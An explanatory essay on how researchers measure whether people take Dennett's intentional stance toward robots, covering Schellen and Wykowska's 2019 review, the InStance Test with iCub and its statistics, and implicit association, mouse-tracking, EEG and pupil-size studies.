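# Schellen and Wykowska on how to measure the intentional mindset toward robots

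## What Schellen and Wykowska asked, and the idea of the intentional stance

Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people perceive, use and work alongside robots, including how people explain what a robot does. When a robot turns its head towards a ball, an onlooker can attribute the movement to a camera and a motor, or suppose that the robot wants the ball. Researchers want to know when people attribute wants and beliefs to a robot, what prompts them to, and whether it changes how they treat the robot. Schellen and Wykowska (2019) reviewed the work on these questions in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* and concluded that the field had no reliable way to tell when people make such attributions.

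Elef Schellen and Agnieszka Wykowska were both at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa, in a group that studies social cognition, the mental processes people use to perceive and respond to one another. Their paper, *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, is a mini review that summarises and criticises other people's experiments and contains no new data. Wykowska conceived the topic and structure and revised the text, and Schellen searched and reviewed the literature. The European Research Council funded the paper under a grant to Wykowska titled "InStance: Intentional Stance for Social Attunement", so it is part of a larger research programme on the same subject.

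The "intentional mindset" in the title is an attitude that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett had called the intentional stance almost fifty years earlier.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett started from the practical problem of predicting what a thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies for this and called them stances. He set them out more fully in *True Believers* (1981), which became the second chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

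Taking the physical stance means predicting how a thing will behave from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. In Dennett's example, a cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner.

The design stance predicts what a thing will do from its purpose, ignoring what it is made of. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its exterior, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction holds only as long as the clock works. Dennett remarks that to predict the behaviour of an alarm clock full of liquid helium, one has to go back to physics.

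The intentional stance leaves out the mechanism too. In Dennett's procedure, the observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For example, if a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another, an observer can predict that it will head for the cheese because it wants to eat and stay alive. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the mouse's brain or training to make this prediction.

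Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. He wrote that the best of these had already become too complex for their designers to predict from the program. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. Such predictions are riskier than predictions about alarm clocks. They fail if the machine breaks down, and also if it works as designed but the design makes it play badly, because the observer has assumed that it will choose well. For Dennett, the choice of stance depends on what works. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

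Researchers who study robots have largely dropped the assumption that the system chooses well. Schellen and Wykowska define the stance by its reference to mental states and do not mention rationality. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects to this omission across the field. Suppose two people watching a robot vacuum cleaner both think that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do the most sensible thing given that desire and belief. The second expects it to obey a fixed rule, such as turning towards whichever room contains the docking station. Both attribute beliefs and desires to the robot, and they will often predict the same movement, but only the first person is taking the stance that Dennett described. Datteri concludes that existing tests capture half of the stance. This seems right as a reading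 of Dennett. The distinction matters most for research on what people expect a robot to do next. Datteri grants that it may matter less for quick reactions, such as following a robot's gaze, which need not involve reasoning about rational choice.

### Minds, anthropomorphism and theory of mind

Dennett's 1971 definition of the intentional stance covers any system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so people can take the stance toward a robot whether or not it has a mind. Someone who describes a chess computer's stored information and goal settings will make the same prediction as someone who describes what it thinks and wants. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, explains that two observers who ascribe the same mental states to a robot should make the same predictions about it, even if only one of them takes those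 states to be real.

Dennett later went further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if people can use the intentional stance to predict a large amount of its behaviour reliably, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. On this view, a robot that people could predict in this way would have beliefs. Schellen and Wykowska, by contrast, hold that social robots lack beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, though engineers may program them to act as if they had some.

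Researchers often blur the difference between interpreting a robot's behaviour as if it had a mind and believing that it has one. In *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, Thellman and Ziemke (2019) separate four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. Their example is a Donald Duck cartoon. Viewers know that Donald has no mental states, but they still make sense of the chase by supposing that he is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. Similarly, a person may describe a robot's behaviour in terms of what it wants but deny that it has a mind when an experimenter asks. Asking people whether a robot has a mind is therefore a poor way to test whether they take the intentional stance. Thellman and Ziemke care most about whether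 the stance yields good predictions, which they thought researchers had hardly examined. Schellen and Wykowska concentrate on when people take the stance and what changes when they do.

The stance is also narrower than anthropomorphism, which is the attribution of any human trait to something that is not human. A person who finds a robot's face friendly, or feels sorry for it when it falls over, anthropomorphises it, but takes the intentional stance only when using the robot's supposed beliefs and desires to explain or predict what it does. Dennett accepted that the two overlap. He called the stance "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" when writing about imaginary creatures on a distant planet, because it attributes human rationality, perception and action to them but not human tastes and pleasures.

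Theory of mind is a related concept. It is the ability to reason about other people's mental states and to understand that these can differ from one's own and from the facts. Psychologists test it with the story of Sally and Anne, in which Sally sees where an object is and leaves, and Anne then moves it. Children are asked where Sally will look for the object. A child who names the new place fails, because the child has missed that Sally now holds a false belief. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, point out that this child may still have explained Sally's behaviour by what she thinks and wants, and so have taken the intentional stance toward her. In their view, taking the stance toward people is necessary for theory of mind but not enough for it.

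The distinction determines what an experimenter should compare. Tests of theory of mind contrast one mental state with another, such as a true belief with a false one. According to Marchesi and colleagues, a test of the stance has to contrast an explanation by mental states with an explanation by design or physics. Thellman and Ziemke instead recommend putting a robot in Sally's place, since a participant who correctly predicts where it will look must have ascribed the false belief to it. The two groups disagree mostly because their aims differ. A false-belief task shows whether people can use the stance to predict behaviour, while a choice between two explanations shows which one they favour.

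### The argument of the review

Schellen and Wykowska begin by explaining why the intentional stance toward robots matters. People efficiently pick up social signals from one another, such as a glance towards an object, and they might use the same mental processes with a robot if they took the intentional stance toward it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants believed they were dealing with either a person or a machine. In economic games, for instance, people cooperated less readily with a partner they took for a computer, and brain regions associated with social cognition were less active.

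These experiments are weaker evidence about the intentional stance than they appear. Schellen and Wykowska reason that anyone who believes a partner is human has thereby taken the intentional stance. That is plausible, but such a person also believes other things, for example that the partner has feelings and could resent unfair treatment, and these beliefs might explain the extra cooperation. Early in the review, the two write that an intentional mindset "might be crucial" for good interaction with robots. This fits the evidence better than their later claim that the findings "demonstrate" that engaging the brain's social capacities improves interaction with non-human agents.

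Schellen and Wykowska then sort the research by whether the stance is the cause or the outcome. In the first kind of study, researchers tell participants different things about what controls a robot, keep its behaviour identical, and look for differences in how people respond. In the second kind, researchers vary the robot's gaze, speech or general behaviour and test whether people begin to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. Schellen and Wykowska acknowledge that real encounters mix the two. They cite a 2011 experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues in which an on-screen figure's gaze behaviour and people's expectations about it both affected how human they judged it to be.

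Schellen and Wykowska see the main obstacle as measurement, since a researcher needs some way of measuring the intentional stance to know whether a robot's behaviour brought it on. Datteri, who sorts the studies in much the same way, gives a reason to think the problem also affects experiments that impose the stance by instruction. Telling people that a human controls a robot makes them more likely to take the stance toward it, but in the gaze experiments he examines, the researchers did not make sure that the instruction had worked, and could not have done so without a measure.

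The methods had little in common. One team built mobile rubbish bins that moved towards litter, twisting and bowing, and concluded that children attributed intentions to the bins because the children often put the litter in. Another team had a robot do something unexpected during a game that made it more likely to win, and took the players' feeling of having been deceived as a sign that they had adopted the intentional stance. A third gave people a brief encounter with a remote-controlled chair and asked them outright which of Dennett's stances they had adopted. The inference from the bins is the weakest, because a child can work out from the design stance alone that a bowing bin is for rubbish, without supposing that it wants anything.

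Few of the methods had been thoroughly validated, meaning tested to see whether they measure what researchers intend them to measure. The teams also had no common measure, which made their results hard to compare and, according to Schellen and Wykowska, impossible to pool in a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size, for example the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores within them, and then averages the effect sizes across studies. Researchers can compute an effect size for almost any experiment with two groups, but an average of litter in bins and feelings of having been deceived would have no clear meaning.

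Schellen and Wykowska wanted a valid measure that the whole field would share, and that was sensitive enough to detect a change in a person's attitude after an encounter with a robot. They also hoped it would depend less on what people say about themselves. Explicit measures, such as interviews and questionnaires, use what people say or choose when asked. Implicit measures use something other than the content of an answer, such as response time, mouse movement, pupil size or brain activity.

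Their remaining criticisms concern a study's setting. Experimental control means keeping everything constant except the factor under study, so that researchers can trace a difference to it. Ecological validity is how well a result holds for ordinary encounters outside the study. It is hard to get much of both. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2024), in *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, rate pictures on a screen very high for control but low for how well the findings might generalise to real life. They rate interaction between two people medium to low for control and very high for generalising.

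Schellen and Wykowska criticise two ways of studying the intentional stance toward robots. Many engineers let people interact with a robot more or less freely, which resembles how people would eventually use it but makes it impossible to tell which part of its behaviour led them to adopt the stance. Surveys with written scenarios or pictures avoid that problem, but respondents are thinking about a described behaviour, not reacting to a robot in front of them. This is a concern about ecological validity, although the review doesn't use that term.

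### A questionnaire from the same laboratory

Schellen and Wykowska single out one existing questionnaire as made specifically to measure the intentional stance toward robots. It shows photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and describes each scene twice, once in terms of mental states and once in terms of mechanics and design. They introduce it as "a novel questionnaire" but do not mention in the text that it came from Wykowska's laboratory. The reference list gives it as a 2018 preprint with Wykowska as a co-author. Marchesi and colleagues published the journal version in March 2019, two months after the review.

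Schellen and Wykowska found that the field lacked a proper measure when their own laboratory was about to publish one, a questionnaire. This is relevant to how much weight their judgement of the rival methods deserves. But they also criticise the questionnaire for showing only one type of robot, although people perceive different robots very differently, and for collecting judgements about depicted behaviour, the same fault they had found with other surveys.

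## Measuring the stance by asking people

The most direct way to find out whether people take the intentional stance toward a robot is to ask them, as Terada and colleagues did in 2007 with a remote-controlled chair. In *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, Schellen and Wykowska object that this requires some knowledge of Dennett's terms and relies on introspection, which is notoriously unreliable. The first objection seems overstated because, according to Datteri, the researchers described the three stances to participants before asking. Participants also favored the intentional stance more when the chair's movements were reactive than when they were periodic. Introspection is the bigger problem, because someone who picks the intentional stance may be reporting which description suits the chair in hindsight, rather than how they thought about it as it moved.

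Interviews let people use their own words. Sirkin and colleagues interviewed people about a robotic footstool and judged from their answers how much intentionality they attributed to it. Schellen and Wykowska accept that this takes less introspection than choosing a stance, but it still depends on self-report, and qualitative answers are hard to compare between conditions or studies. Researchers could make them easier to compare by counting the mentalistic phrases in each transcript, but the data would still be self-reported.

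Terada and Ito asked players whether a robot had deceived them instead of asking about stances. Schellen and Wykowska object that other factors can influence this indirect measure. For example, a player might feel deceived by whoever programmed the robot while taking the design stance toward the robot itself.

Other researchers describe a behaviour and ask people to rate it. Marchesi and colleagues summarise a 2017 experiment in which Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed people images and short descriptions of a person or a humanoid robot doing something well or badly, such as making a fantastic cake or burning it. Participants rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. The ratings for robot and person were very similar, although people were less confident about the robot. De Graaf and Malle found a similar match in 2018. Schellen and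 Wykowska faulted these surveys for describing behaviour instead of letting people react to a robot. The wording may also affect the result, since "makes a fantastic cake" already presents the behaviour as an action with a goal, for both the robot and the person.

General robot questionnaires produce scores that researchers can compare. The best known include the Godspeed series, which covers anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Schellen and Wykowska point out that neither Godspeed nor its alternatives were designed to measure the intentional stance. A person can find a robot likeable and safe without attributing its behaviour to beliefs. One alternative, the Psychological Humanoid Impression Items, has a subscale on whether a robot has intentions of its own, but nobody had explicitly validated it as a measure of the stance.

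People give inconsistent answers when asked directly which mental states a robot has. Thellman and Ziemke cite one study in which people attributed memory and planning to robots, but not fear or pain. In another, people were willing to say that a robot saw red or smelled a banana, and denied it only states that feel good or bad. A third found that the answers depended on what the robot was for. Researchers also use different names for what they are measuring. In 2022 Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke published a systematic review, *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. Datteri (2025) reports that they found terms such as "mind perception", "theory of mind" and "intentional stance" used for what they took to be one phenomenon, and recommended calling it "attribution". A common name would help researchers find each other's studies, but it would hide differences between these ideas that matter when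 choosing a measure.

### How the InStance Test works

Wykowska's laboratory designed the InStance Test so that participants can take it without knowing Dennett's vocabulary or having an opinion about the robot's qualities. It has 34 scenarios, each a row of three photographs in which iCub grasps, points, looks at something or moves its head. In 20 of them iCub is alone, in 13 it is with one or more people, and one shows only a human arm pointing. The researchers kept iCub's facial expression the same throughout so that a smile would not bias people towards a mentalistic answer.

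Two sentences appear below the photographs, one mentalistic and one mechanistic, with a slider between them. The slider starts in the middle, and the participant moves it towards the sentence that seems to describe the story more plausibly. The mentalistic sentence is on the left in half the scenarios and on the right in the rest, and each participant sees the scenarios in a random order. The researchers convert each slider position to a number from 0 (wholly mechanistic) to 100 (wholly mentalistic), and a participant's InStance score is the average over all the scenarios. Researchers can compare a person's scores from before and after meeting a robot.

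The test's results depend on how its sentences are worded. In the scenario that Schellen and Wykowska reproduce, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, either because it "thinks it deserves more" or because it "is counting". They present counting as the mechanistic option, and it is mechanistic in the sense that a turnstile counts passengers without anyone crediting it with beliefs. But when a person looks at three coins and counts them, counting is a mental act, usually done to find out how many there are. A participant who thinks that iCub wants to know how much money it has would move the slider to "counting", and the test would record a mechanistic answer. The first sentence also assumes more than the second, so a participant could reject it simply because nothing in the photographs suggests that iCub thinks it deserves more.

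Datteri makes a similar objection to another scenario, in which a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mentalistic sentence is that iCub understood she wanted the ball, and the mechanistic one is that iCub tracked her hand movements. Datteri argues that tracking a hand implies internally representing where the hand is, which is close to having a belief about it.

Before using the sentences, the laboratory had fourteen people with philosophy degrees rate each one from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The raters did not see the photographs, and the sentences referred to "Agent A" to hide the fact that the subject was a robot. The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, just below the midpoint. Marchesi and colleagues then rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage. They describe no second round of ratings, so it is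 unclear how far the rewriting solved the problem. The mechanistic sentences are the weaker half of the test, even though the raters may have found the sentences more mentalistic than participants would, because an unnamed agent that counts sounds like a person.

### The 2019 results

Marchesi and colleagues gave the test online to 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72, most of whom were unfamiliar with robots. The average score was 40.73, but averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so scores depended heavily on the scenario.

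To show that people sometimes chose mentalistic explanations, the researchers tested whether the average score differed from 0. They used a one-sample t-test, which divides the distance between the average and a reference value by the standard error (the uncertainty in the average). They reported a large value, t(105) = 28.80. But 0 is the lowest possible score, so the average exceeds 0 unless every participant pushes every slider all the way to the mechanistic sentence. Even the most mechanistic scenario would pass this test, since its average of 10.07 and standard deviation of 20.62 give a t of about 5.

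The midpoint, 50, is a more informative reference value than zero. Dividing the reported mean, 40.73, by the reported t value, 28.80, gives a standard error of about 1.41. Against the midpoint, t is (40.73 − 50) / 1.41, or about −6.6. The data show a clear lean towards mechanistic explanations, which the paper describes as a slight bias.

A later analysis has a related flaw. Among the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, the researchers put the 62 who scored below 50 in a mechanistic group and the 27 who scored above 50 in a mentalistic group. They then tested whether each group's average differed from 50, but splitting people at 50 had already made a difference almost inevitable.

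The paper's main conclusion, that people sometimes choose to describe iCub in terms of what it thinks and wants, still holds because other results support it better. Nine of the 34 scenarios averaged above 50, and 27 of those 89 people favoured mentalistic explanations overall.

The researchers also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. Alpha measures how far the answers to different items rise and fall together, and values above about 0.8 usually count as good. It also rises with the number of items. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 34 items, an alpha of 0.83 needs an average correlation of only about 0.13. The scores are consistent enough to compare people with one another, but answers to any two scenarios are usually only weakly correlated. Alpha also can't show whether the items measure the intentional stance, since a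 test of how much people enjoy whimsical stories about robots could have an equally high alpha.

### The 2021 revision

In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) examined which scenarios belonged together. They gave all 34 to 353 French speakers and first dropped two that participants had found confusing. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that the same people tend to answer in the same way, and repeatedly discarded scenarios that did not fit. This left two groups of six scenarios, one in which iCub interacts with a person and one in which it is alone.

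People gave more mentalistic answers to the scenarios that showed iCub with a person, which averaged 50.78, than to those that showed iCub alone, which averaged 30.62. A second sample of 135 French speakers, who saw only the twelve selected scenarios, gave nearly the same averages, 49.19 and 28.35.

The 2019 paper reported no difference between social and solitary scenarios, but its analysis could not have shown a difference in averages because it examined only whether answers to scenarios with the same number of people were correlated. The published figures for each scenario do differ, averaging about 50 for the 13 that involve people and about 35 for the other 21. The six highest-scoring scenarios all show iCub with one person.

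Spatola and colleagues suggest that people find interactions harder to make sense of than solitary actions, so they turn to the intentional stance to simplify them. That may be right, but the two groups of scenarios also have different sentences. Perhaps it is easier to write a convincing mentalistic sentence about iCub handing someone a ball than about iCub looking at a cube. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs of scenarios that have the same sentences but differ in whether the photographs include a person.

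It is also uncertain whether the test measures one thing or two. The two groups of answers correlated at about 0.55, and a one-factor model fitted the second sample almost as well as a two-factor model. The one-factor model scored 0.90 on the comparative fit index, a common measure of fit for which 0.90 is the usual minimum, and the two-factor model scored 0.92. Spatola and colleagues leave the question open. Researchers who use the test should still report the two averages separately, because the overall score depends on how many of the scenarios include people.

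The twelve-item version is more coherent than the original. Its alphas of 0.77 and 0.74 are lower than in 2019, but each group has only six items, so these alphas imply average correlations between items of about 0.36 and 0.32, well above the original's 0.13.

The evidence that the test measures the right thing is weaker. In the first sample, scores on the social and solitary scenarios each correlated at about 0.4 with how much agency people attributed to iCub on a separate scale. In the second sample, people rated a photograph of a different humanoid robot, either NAO or Pepper. The correlation with agency fell to 0.22 for the social scenarios and to 0.08 for the solitary ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the test measured a general tendency to take the intentional stance toward robots, the correlations should have fallen less. This supports Schellen and Wykowska's complaint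 that a test with one robot may not generalise.

A prediction about need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought, also failed. In their introduction, Spatola and colleagues reason that people explain robots by analogy with humans unless they make the effort to find a more accurate explanation, so people who enjoy effortful thought should take the intentional stance less. They found the opposite, with positive correlations of 0.22 and 0.26. They nevertheless describe the result as supporting their hypothesis, explaining that people who enjoy thinking want to make a robot's behaviour predictable and use the intentional stance to do so. Both accounts are plausible, but a theory that can explain either result gets little support from the one that occurred. The correlations are also small.

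### What a mentalistic answer shows

Suppose a participant moves the slider all the way to the sentence about iCub thinking it deserves more. The participant may believe that iCub has thoughts, or may just find this a natural way to describe the scene. Datteri notes that the test can't distinguish the two, and that people may also hide their real view, for instance because they worry the experimenter will laugh at them for thinking a robot has a mind.

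Few people seem to believe that robots have thoughts. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers which of three positions best matched their own. Of these, 71.2 per cent said that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24.2 per cent did not know, and only 4.5 per cent, three people, said that robots have them. When asked whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions, 18.2 per cent said yes. Most people kept their answer about future robots after answering a set of questions about the nature of thinking. The study was a small pilot with a convenience sample, and the participants did not take the InStance Test. Still, 4.5 per cent is so far below the share of mentalistic answers in the Italian and French samples that many of those answers were probably not meant literally.

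Taking the intentional stance toward a robot doesn't require believing that it has a mind, so the test need not detect that belief. Datteri thinks the distinction rarely matters for the questions researchers use the test to answer. It would matter to someone studying whether people think a robot deserves moral consideration.

Datteri (2025) argues that attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so choosing a sentence in a questionnaire is at most evidence of an attribution. On that definition, a person who knowingly speaks as if iCub were greedy has not attributed greed to it. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects how researchers should report their results. They can safely write that "participants chose mentalistic descriptions", but they need to define attribution if they write that "participants attributed mental states".

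The slider also relies on the assumption that the two kinds of explanation are opposites, as Spatola and colleagues acknowledge. A chess player might say both that the computer wants to protect its queen and that it is running a search algorithm. On the slider, this player has to choose one or stay in the middle, which is also where someone who finds both sentences silly might stay. Datteri adds that an explanation can be both mentalistic and mechanistic if the person thinks of the robot's beliefs and desires as parts of a mechanism that works by fixed rules.

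The 2019 answers clustered towards the two ends of the slider, and Marchesi and colleagues took this as a sign that people think about the robot in one way or the other. But the instructions asked participants to move the slider towards the more plausible sentence, which encourages them to favour one explanation. Asking participants to rate each sentence separately would show whether people who accept one explanation also reject the other.

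The wording of the options can also hide how people would describe a robot in their own words. Thellman and Ziemke cite an experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified" the location. People preferred "identified", which doesn't attribute a mental state to the robot. The options in the InStance Test often differ much more, such as cheating at cards and losing one's balance. Spatola and colleagues concede that cheating also involves a moral judgement.

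A score of 40.73 can't show how close iCub comes to being treated like a person, because there is no comparable score for a human. Marchesi and colleagues tried to get one using photographs of a person doing the same things, but gave up. Sentences about calibrating motors made little sense when applied to a person, and the person had to copy iCub's stiff posture and blank expression. Participants found the task very strange and the human robotic. Rewriting the sentences to suit a human would have made it a different test. A robot without human features was no better as a comparison, since many of the sentences refer to where iCub is looking. The score is still useful for comparing people, or groups who have had different experiences with iCub.

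The test also asks people to explain what iCub has already done, by choosing a reason for the actions shown in photographs. Thellman and Ziemke want a measure of prediction. People must say what a robot will do, and the researcher must be able to tell that they based the prediction on a particular mental state they ascribed to the robot. Thellman and Ziemke's false-belief task, with a robot in Sally's place, is meant to meet both requirements. They also recommend versions that record eye movements or response times without asking people anything.

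Predicting a robot this way may be harder than predicting a person. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with three robots. One can detect objects behind walls, one cannot see through glass, and one senses the world as most people do. To predict each robot, a pedestrian has to work out what it can perceive. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that people start from what they themselves can see and then adjust.

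This creates a difficulty for their own proposal. A participant who wrongly thinks that a robot can see into a closed box will expect it to look in the object's new location, and so will fail the task despite having reasoned carefully about what the robot knows. Success is ambiguous too, because an engineer could reach the right answer by supposing that the robot will go to the last coordinates it stored. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to distinguish the intentional stance from the design stance, though it would not have troubled Dennett, for whom the two descriptions yield the same prediction.

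Datteri considers the assumption of rationality the missing half of the stance, and neither a false-belief task nor the InStance Test measures it directly. Datteri points to a possible model, a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues with twelve-month-old infants. One group repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle. Another saw it take the same curved path when nothing was in the way. The researchers then showed both groups a scene without an obstacle. Infants who had seen the ball avoid the obstacle were more surprised when it curved again than when it went straight, even though they had already seen the curved path. They apparently expected the ball to take the most sensible route. An adult version could ask people which route they expect a robot to take once the obstacle is gone. It would cover only a narrow kind of rationality, but it would separate people who expect the robot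 to choose a sensible route from those who expect it to repeat its earlier one.

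## Measuring the stance without relying on what people say

People taking the InStance Test don't have to describe their own thinking, but they still have to judge which sentence fits a picture. Schellen and Wykowska hoped for a measure that depended less on such judgements, and *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* suggests two kinds. One is a response-time test like the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study attitudes that people may be unable or unwilling to report. The other is a neural marker, a pattern of brain activity that accompanies the intentional stance and that researchers could record without asking questions. Researchers have since tried both and also measured pupil size and mouse movements.

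These measures are harder to interpret than a questionnaire, whose mentalistic sentences mention thoughts or wants. When a pupil widens, researchers have to work out why.

### How sorting speed becomes a score

An Implicit Association Test measures how easily people pair two ideas. In a version about whether robots can feel, pictures of robots and people appear one at a time, mixed with words such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". The participant sorts each item as fast as possible with one of two keys. In one round, robots share a key with the unfeeling words and people share the other key with the sensitive ones. Another round reverses the pairing. Someone who associates robots with a lack of feeling should sort faster with the first pairing.

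The usual score, called D, is the difference between the two average response times, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times across both rounds:

D = (average time with the reversed pairing − average time with the first pairing) / standard deviation

A person who averages 750 milliseconds with the first pairing and 900 with the reversed one, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores just because their responses are slow and erratic. A score of zero means neither pairing was easier.

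In *Mind the Machines*, Li, Terfurth and colleagues (2022) introduced a test of this kind with pictures of people and humanoid robots. Its words come from research on mind perception, which divides judgements about minds into agency (the capacity to act and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). Neither is the same as the intentional stance, since a person can associate robots with planning and still explain a particular robot's action by its programming. The score also only compares robots with people, so it can't show whether someone thinks robots feel nothing or just less than people do.

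A more recent study avoided the human benchmark by comparing robots with other robots. Dolan (2026) reports that in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster generated 48 pictures of humanoid robots, showing each robot with and without eyes. In the first experiment, 200 people rated robots on questions such as whether they could feel fear, and gave higher ratings for both agency and experience when the robots had eyes. Another 100 people took an Implicit Association Test, 51 with agency words and 49 with experience words, and they also associated eyes with more agency and experience.

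The two measures agree here at the group level, but different people took part in each experiment, so the results can't show whether someone who rates a robot highly also has a high association score. The choice of words may also have contributed to the association result. "Mindless" and "unfeeling" are unflattering, and a person who merely finds an eyeless face unpleasant might pair it with them quickly. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025) places the effect at an early, preconscious level of processing, but sorting speed is weak evidence for that because participants know which pictures and words they are sorting.

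### A live version with a Pepper robot

Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception*, adapted the method to a robot in the room. Participants sat at a large display that could turn transparent. Either a Pepper robot or a human actor performed a six-second action behind it, such as waving, blowing a kiss, jogging or drinking. The display then turned opaque, and participants clicked "high" or "low" to indicate how much agency or how much experience the action required.

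The computer recorded the choice, the response time and the path of the mouse. A path that bends towards the rejected option is usually taken as a sign of hesitation. The researchers measured the bend by the path's greatest distance from a straight line and by the area between the path and that line.

They first reported results for 55 people aged 18 to 35, then analysed the full sample of 160, aged 18 to 73, in *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024). The table compares responses to the robot with those to the human actor. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below .05.

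| Measure | 55 younger people | All 160 people |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: "high" choices | More for the robot (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .248) |
| Agency: response time | No significant difference (p = .14) | Slower for the robot (p < .001) |
| Agency: mouse path | No significant difference (both p = .69) | No significant difference (p = .058 and .206) |
| Experience: "high" choices | Fewer for the robot (p = .008) | Fewer for the robot (p = .015) |
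| Experience: response time | Slower for the robot (p < .001) | Slower for the robot (p < .001) |
| Experience: mouse path | More bent for the robot (p = .04 and .02) | No significant difference (p = .082 and .058) |

In both analyses, people chose "high" for experience less often for the robot than for the human, and they took longer to choose for the robot. For agency, only the choices differed between robot and human among the younger people, while only the response times differed in the full sample. This reversal might be due to age, because the full sample adds older people, or to chance, because each analysis involved sixteen main tests, counting the comparisons between types of action. The 55 younger people are also part of the full sample of 160, so the second analysis is not an independent check on the first.

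Speed and choice disagreed more consistently about types of action, with the same pattern in both analyses. When judging agency, people were slower and took a less direct path after communicative actions, such as waving, than after actions like jogging, but their choices did not differ significantly. When judging experience, they chose "high" more often for the communicative actions, but their speed did not differ significantly. Speed and choice therefore seem to carry different information, though people may have been slower only because it is odd to ask how much "ability to do" a wave requires.

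The younger participants' agency choices are also hard to interpret. Pekçetin and colleagues suggest that people expected little of Pepper and were surprised by how well it moved. One participant remarked that it could do everything a human can. If the suggestion is right, participants who chose "high" for Pepper meant high for a robot, so their choices for the robot and the human were not on the same scale.

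It is debatable whether the task is implicit at all. Participants answered a question when they clicked "high", and they had already learned definitions of agency and experience, practising until they reached 80 per cent accuracy. Only the timing and the mouse path are implicit measures. The researchers acknowledge possible doubts because the actions last six seconds, which gives people time to think. Participants were also judging the capacity that an action required, so someone could reasonably hold that blowing a kiss takes a lot of feeling and that Pepper has none.

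### Brain activity and pupil size

Wykowska's laboratory pursued the review's other suggestion, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A 2020 study in *Science Robotics* by Bossi, Wykowska and colleagues related people's brain activity at rest to their InStance scores. According to the summary of that study in *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021), beta activity, a relatively fast brain rhythm, distinguished people inclined towards mentalistic explanations from those inclined towards mechanistic ones.

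A recording made at rest can show, at most, a person's general tendency to take the intentional stance. It can't show whether a robot's behaviour has just led them to take it, which is what Schellen and Wykowska most wanted to measure.

The 2021 study came closer to this by measuring people's pupils after they had watched a robot. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the researchers expected more effort when a robot's behaviour clashed with a person's usual way of explaining robots. They recruited 42 people and analysed data from 34. Each person watched iCub act as if it were playing solitaire on a laptop, occasionally glancing at videos on a second screen. In the humanlike condition, iCub reproduced the varied head and eye movements of a person the laboratory had recorded earlier. In the machine-like condition, it repeated a single pattern.

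Participants saw both behaviours, in one order or the other, and answered half of the InStance Test after each. They heard the sentences through headphones so that reading would not move their eyes. Because brightness also affects pupil size, the researchers compared pupil size during the sentences with pupil size while the person looked at a scrambled version of the same picture.

The InStance scores hardly differed, averaging 43.80 after the machine-like behaviour and 43.44 after the humanlike behaviour (p = .934). The published degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers analysed the scores as if they came from different people, which usually makes a test less sensitive. But the gap was only 0.36 points on a 100-point scale, and in the opposite direction from the expected effect, so there is little reason to think a more sensitive test would have found it.

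A different analysis did find an effect. The researchers counted answers above 50 as mentalistic and those below 50 as mechanistic. They also left out the 13 people whose scores were near the average, keeping 12 with a mentalistic bias and 9 with a mechanistic bias. These 21 people gave more mentalistic answers after the humanlike behaviour (p < .001).

Both results can be correct, because they come from different groups and because the second result ignores how far people moved the slider. But the second result needs replication, since it appeared after researchers simplified the answers and dropped over a third of the sample. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that the raw scores did not change because the first behaviour still influenced people when they saw the second. That influence should have weakened both results, though. Comparing only people's answers after the first behaviour they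 saw would avoid the problem but would leave a smaller sample in each condition.

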